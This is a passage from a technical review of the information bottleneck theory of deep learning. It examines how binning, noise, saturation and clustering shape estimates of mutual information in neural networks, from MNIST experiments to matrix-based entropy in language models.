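They tested both versions on MNIST, using a network with a noisy two-neuron layer so that its input information was finite. As they varied the trade-off in the original objective, it produced only three outcomes: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything. With the squared term, the number of clusters fell from 10 to 6, then 3, then 1 as λ increased. The runs with no compression term, which come closest to ordinary training, kept information about the input that was not needed to predict the label.

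Even the intermediate solutions were hard to interpret. One run produced three clusters, containing the digit 1, the digit 7 and the other eight digits, while other runs with the same λ grouped the digits differently. There is a mathematical reason to expect arbitrary solutions. A representation that copies a 1-bit label half of the time and is otherwise blank holds half a bit of information about each of the input and the label, so it lies exactly on the optimal curve. Yet it captures nothing about which inputs resemble each other, so a layer's being on the curve is not evidence that it has found a useful summary.

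### Networks that can be run backwards

Invertible networks allow exact reconstruction of the input using ordinary arithmetic. This makes them the hardest case for the view that infinite or constant information is a technicality. On that view, the surviving details might sit in decimal places that no later computation could use, so the network has discarded them for practical purposes.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They split each layer's activity into two halves, u and v, and compute the next layer as

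u′ = S(v), v′ = u + F(v).

S rearranges the entries of v, moving neighbouring positions into separate channels where the image needs to shrink. F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To go backwards, one undoes the rearrangement to recover v, computes F(v) again, and subtracts it from v′ to recover u. F never has to be inverted, so it can be arbitrarily lossy. The network can lose information only at the end, where it averages over image positions, applies a ReLU and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes.

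| Network | Invertible up to the final stage | Parameters | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The injective version pads the input with zeros to make the layers wider, while the bijective version keeps the number of activations equal to the number of input values. The injective version matches the standard ResNet's 75.3% accuracy but has about seven times as many parameters. The bijective version is similar in size to the ResNet and scores 2 percentage points lower. Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning could narrow the gap between the two versions, so these figures don't establish whether invertibility itself slightly reduces accuracy. Reconstructing the ImageNet validation images by running the bijective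 network backwards gave an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to machine rounding error.

These results refute the claim that a deep network must discard information about its input, layer by layer, to classify new images well. They do not rely on an estimate of mutual information, so they cannot be an artifact of the choice of bins. They leave open whether discarding information helps networks that are free to do so. They also leave open whether classification is possible without any loss, since the final stage still reduces about 150,000 numbers to 1,000.

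The i-RevNet's layers also change in a way that resembles compression. Linear classifiers applied to the layers became more accurate with depth, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar training image. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final layer responds to small changes in a typical image. Of the roughly 150,000 independent directions in which the image could change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and 10,000 for 97%. The network shrinks most small differences between images to nearly nothing by its last layers, but they can all still be recovered, so its input information stays the same.

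## How saturation and binning make measured information fall

The true input information of a noiseless network is generally infinite or fixed at log₂ n, so it can't explain the long fall in the 2017 measurements. Saxe and colleagues attribute the fall to saturation combined with binning. Tanh neurons saturate as their weights grow, and bins of equal width put nearly all saturated outputs into the same few intervals. They isolated the effect in a model with one hidden neuron, then looked for it in trained networks.

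### One neuron and 30 bins

In the model, the input X is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden neuron multiplies it by a weight w and outputs T = tanh(wX). As in the 2017 experiment, 30 equal intervals divide the range from −1 to 1. Let Q be the interval that contains T. The binned estimate is the entropy of Q:

I(X;Q) = H(Q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

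Here pᵢ is the probability that the output lands in interval i, whose edges are bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁. Because tanh is strictly increasing, each interval of outputs corresponds to one interval of inputs, and

pᵢ = Φ(atanh(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(atanh(bᵢ)/w),

where atanh is the inverse of tanh and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The calculation uses no sample, so it has no sampling error.

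| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Binned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits |

At w = 0.1 the neuron operates on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve. Its outputs stay close to zero, and more than 99% of them fall in the eight central bins. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the estimate comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. At w = 100 any input more than 0.017 away from zero produces an output in an outermost bin, so the binned output carries little more than the sign of the input, which is 1 bit. The true mutual information is infinite in all four cases.

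Weights usually start small and grow during training. Saxe and colleagues argue that this growth is almost unavoidable in a tanh network, because with small weights the network is almost linear and can't compute a nonlinear rule. The weights did grow in the networks they trained. As a neuron's weights grow, the binned estimate rises and then falls. Saturation offers another explanation for why training slowed during the 2017 compression phase. The slope of tanh is almost zero for a saturated neuron, so less of the error signal reaches the weights.

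ReLU behaves differently. Suppose the bins have a fixed width δ and there are as many of them as the outputs need. Half the inputs are negative and give an output of exactly zero. The positive half spreads out in proportion to w. When w is much larger than δ, the estimate is approximately

1 + ½ [log₂(w/δ) + 1.05] bits.

For a ReLU neuron, the first bit records whether the neuron is on. The rest records how strong its output is when it is on, which is half the time. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds about half a bit, without limit. ReLU outputs have no maximum near which large values pile up, so growing weights never lower the estimate.

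### Tanh and ReLU in trained networks

For the full-sized test, Saxe and colleagues started from the 2017 code, with layer widths of 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 and random batches of 256 examples. Their tanh network reproduced the published result. They then replaced tanh with ReLU everywhere except in the output layer. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they trained the network first, found the largest activity it reached, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. The binned estimate rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two sigmoidal neurons saturate at both ends. Both networks classified unseen patterns well.

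The neurons' activity fits the one-neuron account. In the tanh network, the outputs of the last three layers gathered in the top and bottom bins. In the ReLU network, the share of outputs at zero stayed roughly constant while the positive outputs spread further apart.

To check that the result didn't depend on a tiny network or on bins, Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, with widths of 784-1024-20-20-20-10. Here they used a kernel density estimate. This method adds imaginary Gaussian noise Z, with variance σ² for each neuron, and asks how well the noisy activity identifies the input. For n inputs, an upper bound on the answer is

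I(X;T+Z) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²)],

where tᵢ is the layer's activity for input i. If all the activities lie far apart compared with σ, only the term with j = i contributes to the inner sum, and the bound is log₂ n. If all the activities coincide, the bound is zero.

Saxe and colleagues set σ² to 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32, which is quite coarse for tanh outputs that range only from −1 to 1. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. This MNIST result comes from a single training run for each network. They kept three of the hidden layers at 20 neurons because the estimate is more accurate for narrow layers.

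The same method gave the same contrast on the 2017 task, averaged over 50 runs, although the fall in the tanh layers was smaller than with bins. Saxe and colleagues also tried two other activation functions on this task. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), produced a modest fall. It saturates at both ends like tanh but more slowly, so an input of 4 gives 0.8 with softsign and 0.999 with tanh. Softplus, the smoothed ReLU ln(1 + eˣ), produced no fall.

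A third method estimates a layer's continuous entropy from the distance between each activity and its second-nearest neighbour. If the noise has a fixed size, entropy and mutual information differ only by a constant, so they rise and fall together. Several tanh layers showed compression by this measure, but no ReLU layer did. However, a layer's continuous entropy rises by 1 bit per neuron when all its outputs double. All three methods therefore depend on the size of the activity, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

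Tanh does not always produce a visible fall in measured information. Geiger describes a 200-layer network that Abrol and Tanner trained on MNIST from Gaussian starting weights. The kernel density estimates of information rose quickly to log₂ n in all but the last layer and stayed there, with both tanh and ReLU.

### Moving the bins

Bins of equal width on a tanh neuron's output correspond to very unequal ranges of its summed input. The last of the 30 bins covers outputs from 0.933 to 1, which correspond to all summed inputs above 1.68. Summed inputs of 3, 4 and 3,000 would therefore all fall in this bin.

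Saxe and colleagues repeated the analysis with bin edges spaced evenly from −50 to 50 along the summed input and then passed through tanh, which packed the bins tightly near −1 and 1. In the one-neuron model, the estimate kept rising as the weight grew. In the full tanh network, most layers no longer compressed. The architecture and training were unchanged, so the compression in those layers depended on where the analyst put the bin edges.

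The network uses neither placement, so it is hard to say which is right. One argument for equal bins on the output is that the next layer receives the output, and the difference between 0.995 and 0.999 hardly affects that layer unless the connecting weight is large. But such weights can be large, and the network passes on the full value. The alternative bins are odd too, since their outermost edges separate values that a computer rounds to exactly 1 or −1.

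In the one-neuron model, the estimate still falls when the equal-width bins are made narrower. Between w = 1 and w = 3, it drops by about 1.4 bits with 30 bins, and the drop approaches 2.5 bits as the bins become infinitely narrow. Narrower bins can prevent the fall only when the number of inputs is finite, because they then eventually give every input its own pattern. Geiger cites Schiemer and Ye, who found that with small bins many deep layers stay at the point (log₂ n, I(X;Y)) throughout training.

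### Noise that exists only in the analysis

Adding noise or bins for the sake of measurement has two further consequences. One is that the estimates need not obey the data processing inequality. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the imaginary noise in two successive layers, and let f be the map between them. The analyst measures T₁ + Z₁ in one layer and T₂ + Z₂ in the next, but T₂ is f(T₁), without any noise from the layer before. The actual chain is

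X → T₁ → T₂ → T₂ + Z₂,

and T₁ + Z₁ is not part of it. The theorem guarantees only that the second estimate is no greater than I(X;T₁), which is no constraint at all when I(X;T₁) is infinite. To restore the inequality, the noise would have to pass through the network, so that the second layer computed f(T₁ + Z₁) + Z₂.

A small example shows how an estimate can rise with depth. Let the input X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Layer 1 computes tanh(0.01X), which gives roughly 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. All four values fall into the same one of the 30 bins, so the estimate is 0 bits. Layer 2 multiplies by 20 and applies tanh again, which gives about 0.20, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66. These fall into four different bins, so the estimate rises to 2 bits, which is the true value in both layers.

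Such violations also occur in practice. Geiger cites a network by Schiemer and Ye with layer widths of 12-3-2-12-2-2, in which the fourth layer had a higher estimate than the third throughout training. The fourth layer's 12 neurons allowed far more combinations of bins than the third layer's 2.

Label information is finite, but estimates of it can also be wrong. Geiger discusses kernel density estimates by Fang and colleagues for three networks that each classified more than 95% of MNIST test images correctly. With ten equally common digits, predictions that accurate carry at least about 2.9 bits about the label. The final layer produces the predictions, so its true label information can't be lower. Yet the estimates levelled off at about 1 bit in one network and 2 bits in another. Geiger suggests that the assumed noise may have been too large.

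The other consequence is that the estimate changes when one rescales a layer, even if the network's function stays the same. Take a linear network with one hidden neuron, T = wX, and an output vT. Dividing w by c and multiplying v by c leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the two networks generalise identically. Now add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the hidden neuron, for measurement only. With a standard normal input, the information is

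I(X;T+Z) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/(c²σ²)).

Saxe and colleagues print this formula without the factor ½, which doubles every value but doesn't affect their argument. With w = σ = 1, the results are:

| Scaling c | Hidden weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.007 bits |

With fixed noise, mutual information is therefore no longer invariant under invertible maps, so it cannot serve as a common scale for comparing architectures.

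The same rescaling is possible in a ReLU network, because ReLU(x/c) equals ReLU(x)/c for any positive c. In a ReLU network whose estimate rises during training, one could divide a layer's weights and constants by a larger number at each epoch and multiply the next layer's weights by the same number. This would not change the function the network computes at any epoch, but the estimate would fall instead of rising. The steady rise that Saxe and colleagues measured in ReLU layers thus reflects the growing size of the activity, much as the fall in tanh layers reflects saturation.

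### Estimators that found compression in ReLU networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the criticism. According to Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, they argued that Saxe and colleagues had missed the compression because their estimates of mutual information were poor. Noshad and colleagues set out to test this with an estimator of their own, EDGE. It works as follows:

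1. Shift every coordinate of the input and of the layer's activity by a random offset, and round it to a grid of spacing ε.
2. Assign each occupied grid cell at random to one of a limited number of bins. This keeps the number of bins from growing exponentially with the number of neurons.
3. Count the Nᵢ examples in input bin i, the Mⱼ examples in activity bin j and the Nᵢⱼ examples in both, and compute Σ (Nᵢⱼ/n) log₂[n Nᵢⱼ/(Nᵢ Mⱼ)]. This is the usual formula for mutual information with frequencies in place of probabilities.
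4. Repeat for several values of ε and take a weighted average, with weights that make the largest errors cancel.

The running time grows only linearly with n. For sufficiently smooth distributions, Noshad and colleagues prove that the mean squared error shrinks at a rate of 1/n.

Noshad and colleagues applied EDGE to the same 784-1024-20-20-20-10 architecture on MNIST, averaging over 20 random starts. All the hidden layers compressed to varying degrees with both ReLU and tanh, and test accuracy was about 98% with each. A second ReLU network, with widths of 784-200-100-60-30-10, also compressed. They also fairly criticize the earlier measurement: the upper bound from the kernel density method was sometimes twice the lower bound, so a fall in information could easily have gone undetected.

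The two experiments differ in more than the estimator, so comparing them does not isolate the estimator's effect. Noshad and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, whereas Saxe and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent and a single run.

A deeper problem with the claim that EDGE measures "the exact mutual information" more accurately is that the proof assumes the ratio p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)) is bounded. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, each input produces only one activity, so the ratio is infinite for every pair that can occur and the guarantee does not apply. For a finite set of n images, the true value generally stays at log₂ n, so a falling estimate is further from the truth than a constant one. EDGE may be an excellent estimator where its assumptions hold, but in this setting its output depends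 on the grid, as other binned estimates do.

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) objected more specifically that Saxe and colleagues had used a single set of bins for all ReLU layers and epochs. The largest value reached anywhere in training determined the range of these bins, but maximum activities can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. In a layer with small activity, every output may therefore fall into the lowest bin, and if this happens at the start of training, the information estimate starts near zero and can only rise.

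To fix this, they fitted the bins to the activity, choosing the edges for each layer at each epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activity values. Multiplying a layer's outputs by a constant multiplies the bin edges by the same constant, so the binned estimate does not change. They also adapted the kernel density method by making the noise variance proportional to the layer's largest activity. This corrects for scale only in part, because the variance grows with the maximum and not with the maximum squared.

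Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks on the 2017 task, with hidden layers of 10-7-5-4-3 neurons and 50 random starts for each activation function. ReLU networks that differed only in their starting weights behaved differently. Hidden layers compressed in some networks, and in one of these compression came before fitting, the reverse of the 2017 order. Other networks showed only fitting, and in others the information about the input hardly changed. Averaged over all 50 starts, the ReLU estimates were nearly flat. This variation contradicts both the claim that there is a universal compression phase and the claim that ReLU prevents compression.

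Several other functions without upper limits did compress on average, including ELU, which follows an exponential curve below zero, and Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. Ordinary softplus and a version shifted to pass through zero gave different amounts of compression, even though their curves have the same shape.

Tanh still compressed the most. Tanh preserves the order of its inputs, so bins with equal numbers of values divide the outputs just as they would divide the summed inputs. They don't crowd saturated outputs together unless the computer has rounded those outputs to exactly the same number, which Chelombiev and colleagues note often happens near saturation. Either these ties were common enough to cause the fall, or tanh networks lose distinctions in some way that does not depend on equal-width bins. The evenly spaced bins that Saxe and colleagues put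 on the summed input might have hidden such an effect, because growing weights raised the information estimate.

Chelombiev and colleagues also added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to their ReLU networks. Compression then appeared late in training, even with the smallest penalty they tried, and the layers moved towards a common value on the information plane as the penalty increased. Test accuracy kept rising, with no sign of overfitting. Geiger suggests that the penalty may make many ReLU neurons output zero for most inputs. This would be a different mechanism from growing weights, since such a neuron cannot distinguish between those inputs, however finely its output is measured.

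Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of compression in the hidden layers and accuracy, their measure of generalisation, either across individual ReLU networks or across averages for different activation functions. Compression in the output layer did correlate with accuracy in the ReLU networks. This layer uses softmax, which turns its values into class probabilities. Geiger points out that these probabilities settle into fewer bin patterns as a network becomes more confident. The correlation may therefore mean only that more accurate networks were also more confident.

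Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their methods rigorously and that their networks were very small. The edges of their adaptive bins also move at every epoch and lie closest together where activities are densest. Geiger considers the results particularly difficult to interpret because two points on the same curve come from different sets of bins. The bins also correct only for the scale of a whole layer. In a ReLU network, one can rescale each neuron separately without changing the function the network computes, but this still alters the estimate.

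### Better estimates or different noise

In the 2019 version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues reply that the choice of noise or bins is separate from how accurately one estimates the resulting information. An analyst must first decide what to add to the activity, which defines a finite quantity, before asking whether an estimator gets that quantity right.

Their evidence for the distinction is sound. In the one-neuron model, the fall from 4.88 to 1.15 bits is calculated without estimation, so a perfect estimator of the same quantity would give the same fall. They also studied deep linear networks, whose neurons apply no activation function. With Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise of variance 1, an exact formula gives the information in each layer, which did not fall during training in the networks they examined. The criticism that the estimates were poor doesn't apply to either calculation.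 It applies more to the MNIST measurement, where the gap between the upper and lower bounds leaves real uncertainty.

The distinction also limits what Saxe and colleagues can claim for their own ReLU result. If the noise is arbitrary, a finding of no compression depends on an arbitrary choice as much as a finding of compression does. Chelombiev and colleagues measured a different quantity, in which the bins grow with the activity, rather than measuring the same quantity more accurately. There is a reasonable case for their measure because a layer's overall scale is irrelevant to what a ReLU network computes. The same layer can gain information relative to noise of fixed size while losing information relative to noise that grows with its activity.

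The paper's wording changed in this direction between its two versions. In 2018, Saxe and colleagues wrote that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". In 2019, they added "under standard training procedures" and wrote in the discussion that functions such as ReLU do not always compress. They also added to the abstract that the information bottleneck theory's claims reflect the assumptions made to obtain a finite number. This position is more defensible, and neither EDGE nor the adaptive bins refute it.

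Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators are not directly comparable, even though their axes have the same labels. A study that finds compression with one method does not contradict a study that finds none with another. Of the 20 studies in his survey, five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. In 2026, Nothnagel and Geiger still call the evidence inconclusive and regard many earlier analyses as unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists.

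The measurements still reflect changes in how the activity is arranged. A binned estimate can fall only if activities that were in different bins move into the same one, and a kernel density estimate falls when activities move closer together relative to the noise. These changes can be worth knowing about even when no Shannon information has been lost.

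## Compression as clustering of activations

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had unknowingly measured how a layer's activations are arranged. They built networks in which the true mutual information between the input and a layer is finite and can change, measured it during training, and compared it with the positions of the activations.

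### Noise inside the network

In these networks, each hidden layer adds noise to its output before passing it on:

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}) + Z_ℓ.

Here f_ℓ is the layer's usual computation and Z_ℓ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every neuron. The noise is added during both training and testing. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy contrast this with the earlier studies, which used bins and noise only for measurement. Because the noise passes through the network, the data processing inequality holds.

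A noisy network is a useful model of ordinary networks only if it behaves like them. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network on MNIST, using eight random initializations for each noise level. The network averaged 50 validation errors without noise, 50 with σ = 0.05, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and 2,200 with σ = 0.5. With little noise, its internal activity also stayed similar to that of the noiseless network.

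They estimate the information as a difference of entropies, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), as follows:

1. Run every input through the network and record the layer's output just before the layer adds its own noise. Placing a Gaussian of width σ on each recorded point approximates the distribution of T. Compute the entropy of this mixture by random sampling.
2. Run one input x many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers, and compute the entropy of T for that input in the same way.
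3. Repeat step 2 for each input, and subtract the average from the result of step 1.

This resembles a kernel density estimate, except that the network, rather than the analyst, sets the width of the Gaussians. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) provides the underlying theory for estimating the entropy of a signal plus known Gaussian noise. For a layer of d neurons and n samples, the error shrinks like c^d/√n, where c is a constant, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. For one plot, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within about 10% of the vertical scale. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result.

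### Falls that coincide with class clusters

Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron with σ = 0.01 and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The neuron learns a weight w and a constant of about −2.3w, which places the steep part of the tanh curve between 1 and 3. With that constant, the information at different weights is as follows:

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Input information |
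|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 2.00 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.51 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 0.81 bits |

At w = 0.3 the outputs lie far apart compared with the noise, so the neuron distinguishes all four inputs. As the weight grows, the outputs for two and then three inputs of the same class approach the lower limit of tanh, and the noise hides their remaining differences. The 0.81 bits that remain are exactly the information needed to identify the class. In the trained neuron, the information dipped around epochs 1,000 and 10,000, when the second and third points merged with the first.

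Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise with σ = 0.005 to the tanh network from the 2017 experiment, which reached 97% test accuracy. In the fifth hidden layer, which has three neurons, information rose early in training while the activations spread out along a curve. Information began to drop around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster, and dropped further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible outputs. Most members of a cluster belonged to the same class. From the third layer on, the distances between activations for inputs of the same class shrank and formed a distinct group of small values.

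To test whether clustering through saturation caused the falls, they constrained the weights. After each gradient step they made a second update,

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the correction. This pulls the rows of W towards unit length and makes them perpendicular to one another, so the weights can't keep growing. Apart from small early fluctuations, compression disappeared. Most neurons did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and test accuracy was 98%. This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, although the constraint removed saturation and clustering together and so cannot separate their effects.

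Activations can also cluster without saturation. In a network with no activation functions, information still fell as the activations formed clusters and passed into narrower layers. A two-neuron network with leaky ReLU also compressed, though its starting weights were chosen to illustrate the effect. In an ordinary ReLU network, many activations gathered at zero while others kept moving further from it, and the information stayed roughly constant.

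Even true mutual information doesn't always reveal clustering. When Goldfeld and colleagues raised σ to 0.01 in the tanh network, the neurons still saturated and clusters still formed, but the information fell only slightly. The noise already hid most differences within a class before the clusters tightened, so the tightening removed little information. The mutual information mainly reflected the growing distance between clusters, which raises it.

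### What binned entropy tracks

Goldfeld and colleagues also divided the activations of the noisy networks into bins of width 10σ. The entropy of the binned activations differed from the true information, but the two rose and fell together. In a noiseless network, this entropy is the binned estimate of information about the input, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the 2017 curves, and those of Saxe and colleagues, had tracked the clustering of activations.

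Binned entropy can also fail to reveal clusters. In the noiseless convolutional network, the estimates stayed near log₂ n even with only two bins per neuron. Yet after one epoch, images of the same digit were already clearly closer together than images of different digits in the two fully connected layers. In the convolutional layers, these two kinds of distance were barely separated. The binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer fell gradually, but with 128 neurons, images in the same cluster can still differ in at least one neuron's bin.

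Saturation need not produce a large measured loss of information either. In *Learning in PINNs*, Anagnostopoulos, Toscano and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to solve differential equations. At an abrupt transition late in training, the weights grew quickly and the activations became almost binary, most strongly in the middle layers. The researchers describe this saturation as compression, but they found negligible information loss in the deeper layers when they used a relative binning scheme.

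### 512 points in four classes

Geiger illustrates the geometric reading with a layer of two neurons and a data set of 512 points, divided equally among four classes. All the points have different activities, so the true input information on the data set is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The true label information is 2 bits. The binned estimates depend on how the points share the bins:

| Arrangement of the 512 points | Binned input information | Binned label information |
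|---|---|---|
| Each point has its own bin | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class spreads evenly over four bins of its own | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class has one bin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each pair of classes shares one bin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All points share one bin | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With one bin per class, each bin holds a quarter of the points, so the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The activity still contains the other 7 bits, which identify a point within its class, but the bins are too wide to resolve them.

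The estimate can move from one row to another without any change in the network. Suppose the classes form small clusters centred at (±0.5, ±0.5), and the bins in each direction have edges at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each cluster then falls into its own bin. Tripling the bin width, so that the edges lie at −0.75 and 0.75, puts all the points in one bin. Dividing every activity by three while keeping the original bins has the same effect, because the clusters then lie at about (±0.17, ±0.17), inside the central bin. Using very fine bins, or multiplying every activity by a large factor, would raise the estimate to 9 bits.

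A kernel density estimate behaves the same way, with the width of the imaginary noise in place of the bin width. In the formula that Saxe and colleagues used, each point contributes the logarithm of the share of points close to it. If the classes are tight clusters, far apart compared with the noise, that share is 128/512, and the estimate is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Narrower noise raises the estimate towards 9 bits, and wider noise lowers it towards zero.

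### Clustering, shrinkage, low dimension and loss

Clustering is one of several changes that can lower an estimate of input information. It reduces the distances between activations within a group relative to the distances between groups. If the groups match the classes, the estimate of label information can stay high or rise while the estimate of input information falls. Geiger points out that clustering by class could therefore produce both the fitting phase and the compression phase.

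Shrinkage reduces all distances between activations by the same factor, so it can happen without forming groups. It can eventually lower both estimates if the bins are fixed, but has no effect if they scale with the activity. Geiger associates saturation with clustering and a penalty on large weights with shrinkage. In this he differs from Goldfeld and colleagues, who treat clustering as the phenomenon of interest.

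A layer's activity has low dimension when it varies in only a few directions. Suppose 512 inputs produce 512 different points along a line parallel to one neuron's axis. Distinguishing all the points takes 9 bits, but dividing that neuron's activity into 30 bins can capture at most 4.9. If the points spread over a plane, two neurons with 30 bins each can capture all 9 bits. The points on the line need not form clusters, and each point's exact position still identifies its input.

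A layer truly loses information about the input when different inputs produce identical activities. If the 512 points merge in pairs, this information falls from 9 bits to 8, however fine the bins. The 256 remaining activities can be spread as widely as before, so true loss can occur without clustering. Later layers can't recover the lost information, but they can reverse shrinkage with a large enough weight and separate the activities in a cluster by stretching the right differences.

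In a noisy network, clustering and shrinkage do lose information, because the noise blurs nearby activities. If two equally likely activities are a distance d apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best guess about which one occurred is wrong about 2% of the time when d = 4σ, 31% when d = σ and 48% when d = σ/10. The distance relative to the noise therefore determines how much the next layer can learn.

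The distances between activations can also matter without noise, if the later layers cannot enlarge small differences enough to affect a decision. Suppose the later layers stretch distances by at most a factor of 10, and the output must change by at least 0.1 to affect a decision. Activations less than 0.01 apart then lead to the same decision. In a tanh network with exactly orthonormal weights, no later layer can increase any distance, but ordinary tanh networks have no such limit because their weights can grow. Showing that small differences are useless therefore requires measuring how much the later layers amplify them.

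Finite precision also limits how close two activations can be and still be distinguished, but this limit is far smaller than the width of the 30 bins used in the 2017 experiment. Whether differences too small to affect the classification count as lost depends on whether the question is what the network's own later layers can use or what any possible decoder could recover.

Geiger defends the information plane because it summarises the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers per epoch, which can show effects of a training method that accuracy alone would miss. But two numbers cannot fully distinguish clustering, shrinkage and low dimension. Histograms of pairwise distances, like those of Goldfeld and colleagues, show clusters more directly.

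### Matrix-based entropy in vision and language models

Recent work on large models often uses quantities that are geometric by construction. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measure matrix-based entropy. They put the activity vectors of N items into the rows of a matrix A and compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of AAᵀ, which show how much of the total squared length lies along each independent direction. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy is

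S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The result is high when the activity uses many directions equally and low when a few directions dominate. The formula looks like Shannon's, but the pᵢ are not the probabilities of any inputs. Four activities show the difference:

| The four activity vectors | Matrix-based entropy |
|---|---|
| Equal in length and perpendicular to one another | 2 bits |
| The same vectors, doubled in length | 2 bits |
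| The original vectors, each with the same perpendicular vector added, ten times as long | 0.07 bits |
| Four different lengths along one direction | 0 bits |

In every row, the activity identifies which of the four inputs produced it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Shrinking the activities does not change matrix-based entropy, but low dimension and any component that all the activities share affect it strongly.

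Skean and colleagues mostly apply it to the tokens (words or pieces of words) within one text. In Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next token, entropy drops in the middle layers. The drop is deeper in larger models and develops gradually during training. In BERT, which sees the whole text at once, entropy stays high in every layer. In Mamba, which uses a different architecture, entropy varies less across layers. Among image models, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, shows a drop similar to Pythia's. Skean and colleagues did not find this pattern in four vision transformers trained in other ways, and they attribute the drop to next-item prediction.

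Skean and colleagues call the valley information compression and describe the sharp entropy drop at residual connections as information filtering. The measurements don't establish either. The third row of the table shows that the addition at a residual connection can make one direction dominate without losing any information. The entropy rises again after the valley, which the Shannon information of a whole layer cannot do. In AIM, classification from the layers' activity is most accurate at the valley, so low matrix-based entropy evidently doesn't prevent a classifier from reading the object class. They also state that mutual information is at most a layer's entropy, which they interpret as matrix-based entropy, but the last row of the table is a counterexample to that version of the bound.

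Other researchers have adopted the same vocabulary. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) equates higher matrix-based entropy with "better information preservation". *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which uses the measure to choose layers for a method that speeds up text generation, treats it as a sign of how informative a layer is. In Llama-3.1-8B the entropy, and so the spread of activity over directions, starts high, drops sharply and then climbs to a peak around layer 27.

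Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, plot a similar quantity over 1,000 epochs for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replace input information with the information between successive layers. In a noiseless network with finitely many activity patterns, this equals the entropy of the later layer, which they estimate with a matrix-based measure. The estimate rises and then falls, which they interpret as fitting followed by compression. However, the equality holds for Shannon entropy and does not make the matrix-based measure equivalent to Shannon information. Geiger notes that versions of the measure based on a Gaussian kernel can fall when points of the same class move together and the classes move apart. For four tight, equally large clusters, such a version gives about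 2 bits, as the bins did.

A different measure gives the opposite trend with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes running 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B and training a separate network to turn the activations at each layer and token position into a binary code. At a fixed position, the entropy of the code increased with depth. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the inequality limits the information in all positions together, and a transformer layer can copy information from earlier tokens into the current position.

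### Language-model training as lossy compression

*Learning is Forgetting* makes the most direct claim that the two phases of 2017 also occur in language models. It estimates information with a soft version of binning:

1. Scale every activity vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions, and measure the cosine of the angle between the activity and each of them.
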